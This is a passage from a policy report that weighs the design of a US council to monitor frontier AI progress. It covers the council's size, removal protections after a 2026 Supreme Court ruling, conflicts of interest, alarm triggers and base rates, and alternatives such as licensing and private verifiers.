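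Others want a new committee of Congress. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports Senator Ben Ray Luján's argument that task forces and caucuses cannot replace a standing institution. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a joint committee of the House and Senate because of the danger from AI that automates AI research. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs one of the committees that would lose authority over AI, told reporters that taking the subject away from them "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). A select committee would be a good audience for a council's reports, but its members are politicians and could not easily write them.

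### Three members or forty?

A larger council is more accurate only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each member estimates how long a task AI can complete, and each estimate has the same variance, which is the average squared error when nobody is biased. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

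Call the variance of one estimate 1. The sum of n estimates has variance n + n(n − 1)r, because each member contributes 1 and each ordered pair of members contributes r. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

**variance of the average = (1 − r) ÷ n + r**

| Correlation of errors | 3 members | 5 members | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
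| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

If members' errors correlate at 0.5, the variance stays above 0.5 however large the council is. Expanding a council from three members to 40 lowers the variance from 0.67 to 0.51, which reduces the typical error (the square root) by only 12 per cent. Three members whose errors correlate at 0.2 do better than 40 whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI experts, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The true value may well be higher when everyone relies on one tester's results. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, for example, the experts who rely on its chart will all overestimate AI. Agreement between international panels that share a chairman and much of their evidence may likewise reflect shared errors.

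Congress could lower the correlation by appointing people who get their evidence from different places. One member might have tested models, another might have defended a hospital network, and a third might study how firms use software. Each member should write down an estimate before the council meets, so that the first confident speaker does not sway the others. The council should also be able to commission a few tests of its own.

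Five members would probably be enough. With only three, an important field could go uncovered, and one member's illness would leave the council without a third of its members. A United Nations panel can need forty because governments want their regions represented, but a national council does not have that problem.

### Who could dismiss the members?

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect members of certain commissions from dismissal without good cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court (2026) overruled that case by six votes to three. It held that the President had been entitled to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because the commission exercises executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that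 the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without good cause.

On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's distinct history. A new AI council could not claim such a history.

The council might still qualify under another part of the ruling. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to "assist it with its functions", and it distinguished enforcing laws from work of an "investigative and informative nature". So a council that only studied AI and reported to Congress could probably have protected terms. But the Court did not define where executive power ends, so a lawsuit would have to settle the details.

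If the council wrote binding reporting rules to get the information it needs from AI companies, its members would probably lose their protection. The Court listed a similar task, deciding which documents companies must supply before a merger, among the Federal Trade Commission's executive powers.

The best way around this is to have one body collect the information and another interpret it. CAISI, or another agency under the President, would test models and demand records. The council would sit in the legislative branch and have a statutory right to read what the agency holds. A President could still order the agency to stop collecting, but the council could tell Congress exactly which figures the agency had stopped collecting, and a congressional committee could issue its own subpoenas.

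The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, works in roughly this way. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can dismiss the director by a vote. The office has survived publishing unwelcome estimates since the 1970s, probably because Congress needs its figures to pass a budget. An AI council would be safer if Congress also relied on it for a routine task. For example, Congress could require the council's advice before anyone changed the legal definition of a frontier model.

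The Congressional Research Service lists other ways Congress can limit a President's influence over a board, including Senate approval of members, a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and supermajority votes. It warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act. That happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which had no quorum for most of 2025 after President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. An AI council should therefore let whichever members remain publish the report, even if a President has emptied four of the five seats.

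### Part-time advisers and the law of 1972

A council inside the executive branch would be constrained by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 if its members were outside experts who kept their jobs. The Act requires such groups to have a charter and a balanced membership, to announce their meetings in advance and normally to hold them in public. A government official must approve each meeting and its agenda, and can adjourn it. Most such committees expire after two years unless they are renewed.

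These rules stop companies from advising a President in secret, and the law allows closed sessions for classified matters. But the process they require is slow. The National AI Advisory Committee held its first public meeting on 4 May 2022 and its second more than five months later, on 12 October. The rules also give the department being advised a good deal of control over its advisers.

The Act does not apply to groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, so the Council of Economic Advisers can meet whenever it likes. It also covers only bodies that advise the President or federal agencies, so it would not apply to a council that reports only to Congress. Either exemption would be enough, but full-time service would also cut members' ties with their previous employers. Some good scientists, however, would refuse to give up their laboratories.

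### Terms, money and secrets

Fixed terms that end in different years would prevent a new government from replacing every member at once. With five members on five-year terms, one seat would fall vacant each year. A President who made all the appointments would still choose four of the five members in a single term, so leaders of both parties in both chambers should share the choice. They can do so for a body that does not enforce the law. Terms should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it. Five-year terms also make sense because inside knowledge of an AI laboratory stays useful for only about that long.

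U.S. Code (2011) required the Senate's consent for all three economic advisers, while the later version in U.S. Code's *Council of Economic Advisers* requires it only for the chairman. Confirmation lets senators question a nominee about shares and former employers, but it can take months. For an AI council of five, holding a hearing for each nominee and setting a deadline for the vote might be a fair compromise.

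Financial interests are a bigger problem for AI than for economics, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which the White House asked in October to study AI risks, even includes people with a direct financial interest in AI. Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies sell chips to AI developers, according to Zuhair's *President Trump Assembles an AI ‘Dream Team’ to Advise America’s Future*.

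A monitoring council should require members to sell any shares in AI developers before they start, and to wait a year or two after leaving before working for one. Executive-branch officials who must sell shares can often postpone the capital gains tax, and Congress could extend this to council members. Otherwise, a researcher with valuable shares might face a large tax bill for joining the council.

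Some evidence will be classified, so all five members would need security clearances. That would give the executive another way to pressure them, because the President controls access to classified information and can withdraw a clearance from a member he cannot dismiss. The council should therefore base its main report on unclassified evidence and put classified evidence in an annex.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend settling these rules before the first secret finding arrives. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They also point out that a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for foreign spies. That is a reason to let the council's staff read results at the testing agency instead of keeping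 copies.

Most of the money should go to the testers. Federal News Network reports, citing a think tank, that CAISI has received $30 million since 2024, less than either Canada's or Singapore's centre. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would need up to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The council could cost much less. With 40 staff at $300,000 each, including offices and computing, it would need $12 million a year. That is still more than Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, and it would make no sense to spend more on interpreting tests than on running them.

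### What it would publish, and who would answer

The council would publish quarterly updates and an annual report on a fixed date, and it could issue an urgent notice at any time. No official should be able to edit these documents, and each member should be free to add a dissent so that readers can tell whether all five members agreed or three outvoted two.

A named official, such as the Commerce Secretary, should have to accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. The Transportation Secretary gets 90 days to answer the accident board, but that would be too long for AI. If AI time horizons double every four months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, they grow by about two-thirds in 90 days and by a little under a fifth in 30. Allowing 30 days to answer an annual report and seven to answer an urgent notice would be demanding but possible.

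### Several gauges on one page

A council cannot make an unstable measure stable, but it can stop readers from relying on one. Suppose the council met in December 2026 to consider whether AI progress had sped up. METR's tests could no longer measure the best models' abilities precisely, the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen fairly steadily, and OpenAI was reporting rapid gains on research tasks, but only OpenAI could check those gains.

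The council would publish all three series, with their versions and harnesses, and then state how likely it thinks each conclusion is. It might give a 90 per cent chance that progress had not slowed since 2025 and a 60 per cent chance that it had sped up. It should also say what result would change its mind, such as a plateau on new long tasks.

Readers can later check stated probabilities against what happened, which they can't do with a phrase such as "rapid and concerning progress". If the council gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, about seven should happen. Ten events are too few for a firm verdict, but after several years of forecasts outsiders could tell whether the members were habitually too alarmed or too relaxed.

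Nguyen and colleagues want any new standards body to admit that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional, and to revise its methods regularly. They are right, but the council would have to settle on a method before each round of tests. If it chose a scoring method after seeing the results, even honest members would tend to pick the one that fitted their expectations.

### Calling a turning point

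American economists already use collective judgement to date recessions. The Business Cycle Dating Committee, a small group of academics at the private National Bureau of Economic Research, defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its members look at income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production, but have no fixed formula for combining them, so an error in one series doesn't necessarily determine the result.

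That flexibility was useful in 2020. The pandemic recession lasted only two months, which would normally be too short to count, but the committee included it because the fall in economic activity was so deep and widespread.

An AI council could use the same approach to judge, for example, whether AI systems now do most of the work of building their successors. It would first publish a definition in ordinary words, which would outlast several benchmarks. It would then weigh company records, tests and interviews with staff, because no benchmark alone could answer the question.

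But the recession committee's pace would be a serious problem for an AI council. The committee announced on 1 December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. By then Lehman Brothers had failed and Congress had long since passed its first stimulus. The committee waits so that revised data will not overturn its decision, and the delay does little harm to economic historians.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year. A horizon of 16 hours (two working days) would grow to 128 hours (more than three working weeks) before a council that took a year announced a change. The committee was faster in 2020, when it dated the February peak in about four months, but even that delay would allow one full doubling.

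An AI council should therefore judge each question twice. Within two weeks of new evidence, it would publish a provisional judgement with a probability. Some months later, it would publish a final judgement and explain any change. It would sometimes have to withdraw its provisional judgement, and members who were too afraid of that embarrassment would gradually return to the economists' timetable.

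### Alarms set in advance

A government can save time by deciding in advance how it will respond to a result. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends "if-then" triggers for public agencies that use AI, so that a named capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access, an independent review or a suspension. The paper is a synthesis and does not test the idea. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also want capability thresholds set in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so a trigger based on incidents would often lack data.

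Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, devised a well-known economic trigger. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. She designed it to start payments to households without waiting for the committee that dates recessions. It fitted past American recessions very well, but in the summer of 2024 it signalled a recession and none followed. Part of the rise in unemployment came from new workers entering the labour market, which had mattered less in earlier cycles.

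AI alarms would be wrong much more often, because dangerous models are probably rare. In an invented example, 5 per cent of 1,000 models have crossed some danger line, and a test detects 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

1. Fifty models have crossed the line, and the test flags 45 of them.
2. The other 950 have not, and the test flags 95 of them.
3. Of 140 alarms, 45 are true, or 32 per cent.

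Most of the test's alarms are false, which an official told only that it was "90 per cent accurate" would probably not expect. A pass is much more informative, because only five of the 860 models that pass have crossed the line.

If the 140 flagged models were tested again, with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, about 40 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 81 per cent would be true. The second test would also clear another four or five dangerous models by mistake. If both testers used the same harness, their errors would be related and the improvement smaller, just as a large council gains little from members who think alike.

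The first alarm can be useful even though most of its warnings are false. There are 95 false alarms for every 45 true ones, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if the harm prevented in a true case is more than about 2.1 times the harm caused by a needless response. Warning hospitals to install a software update easily meets that condition, but taking a product used by millions off the market might not.

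The response should therefore become stronger as the evidence does. After the first alarm, the developer could have to give a second team access within days and keep the model away from new users in the meantime. Only a confirmed result would go to an official who can restrict the model. Automatic suspension makes more sense for a government office's own use of AI, because the office can return to its old procedures for a week.

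Each trigger would also need a rule for replacing its test. The statute could define the danger, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without help. The council would specify the test, the number of attempts and the harness, and would have to announce any change before testing the next model.

### Objections to a council

Companies might capture the council, so that it gradually comes to treat the industry's interests as the public's. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that even CAISI's rigorous tests are not independent of industry influence, and that a serious research body would study matters such as privacy as well as national security. Rules on members' shareholdings and later jobs would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the council's staff would come from a small professional world and depend on developers to explain their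 systems. Publishing the data wherever possible, so that hostile outsiders can redo the analysis, would probably protect the council better than any rule about members' careers.

Politicians might also use the council to attack opponents or promote their own views. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and advisers he could dismiss would know that when they chose their words. A later President might want the opposite message. A council placed in Congress would still face political pressure, since a majority can cut its budget. If both parties chose the members and members had a right to dissent, a biased report would at least carry a published objection.

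The complaint about duplication is stronger. The United States already has the National AI Advisory Committee, the President's science advisers, a Pentagon committee, the Super Intelligence Force and CAISI. A sixth body that held its own hearings and sent developers its own questionnaires would waste time. If Congress creates a council, it should abolish the National AI Advisory Committee and forbid the council to collect information that CAISI already has.

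Finally, a council's warnings could be correct and still have no effect. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier congressional working groups and committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. Even if officials had a duty to respond to the council, as they do to Britain's climate advisers, they could answer every warning by declining to act. People who think a dangerous release is likely within a year or two have good reason to want something with more power.

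### A licensing regulator

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for releasing AI models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot sell a drug without approval. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an AI agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aviation. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring.

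Licensing would give a measurement immediate consequences. But there is no agreed test that shows a general-purpose model to be safe, whereas a drug trial has an agreed disease and outcome. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and AI time horizons would grow nearly sixfold in that period if they doubled every four months. Licensing would also do little about models a company uses only in-house, unless it covered development as well as sale.

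Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes continuous supervision instead of the single gate. This would cover developers that train with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would test models and inspect each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI automates their own research and report any material change within four business days.

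An emergency order to halt a model would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This limit is sensible, because officials might otherwise use the power against a company they disliked. The regulator would publish an annual summary of the filings, which makes this the alternative closest to public monitoring, but the regulator would largely be reporting on its own success. The scheme would also end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a hostile majority could simply let it lapse.

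### An industry-funded body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of operating in the United States.

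Days later, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Developers had complained about the government's improvised efforts to slow releases, and a permanent body would at least give them predictable rules.

Industry funding could pay for salaries that no government office can match, which may be the best argument for this model. The danger is a conflict of interest like the one exposed in 2008, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues report worries that such members' own interests can shift over time. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but use only money from neutral sources to define what "safe" means. They would also put funding and access, including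 access to internal systems, in the same multi-year agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

A body of this kind would be less independent of the White House than it looks, because it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the President can probably dismiss at will after *Slaughter*.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, which would lapse with the present Congress, the government would license private firms to check the largest developers. Ball (2025) proposed an earlier version of this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several verifiers would compete, and the government could authorise or reject each one.

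Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also argues for overseeing companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. Overseeing companies would cover internal models and working practices, and avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one.

The nonprofit Fathom (2026), where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, welcomed the FRONTIER Act for the same reasons. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, so a market of verifiers will do better than rules fixed in statute. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep the verifiers honest. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

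Competition between verifiers could improve the tests, but it could equally reward the least demanding verifier. A government can easily revoke a verifier's licence after a disaster, but it is much harder to recognise a poor verifier in a year without one, when good and bad verifiers both report no catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks that no healthy market in verification exists yet. It proposes that the government do all the examinations at first, then share them with a verifier chosen by the developer. In the last phase, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's share, though officials would always keep some examinations.

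All three alternatives leave much of the measuring to be invented. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found this gap in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which described how the law would override state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would need. A council could help with any of the three alternatives by comparing results across companies and publishing the disagreements. It should stay separate from whoever grants the licences, because a regulator that has just approved a model will be slow to notice evidence that it made a mistake.
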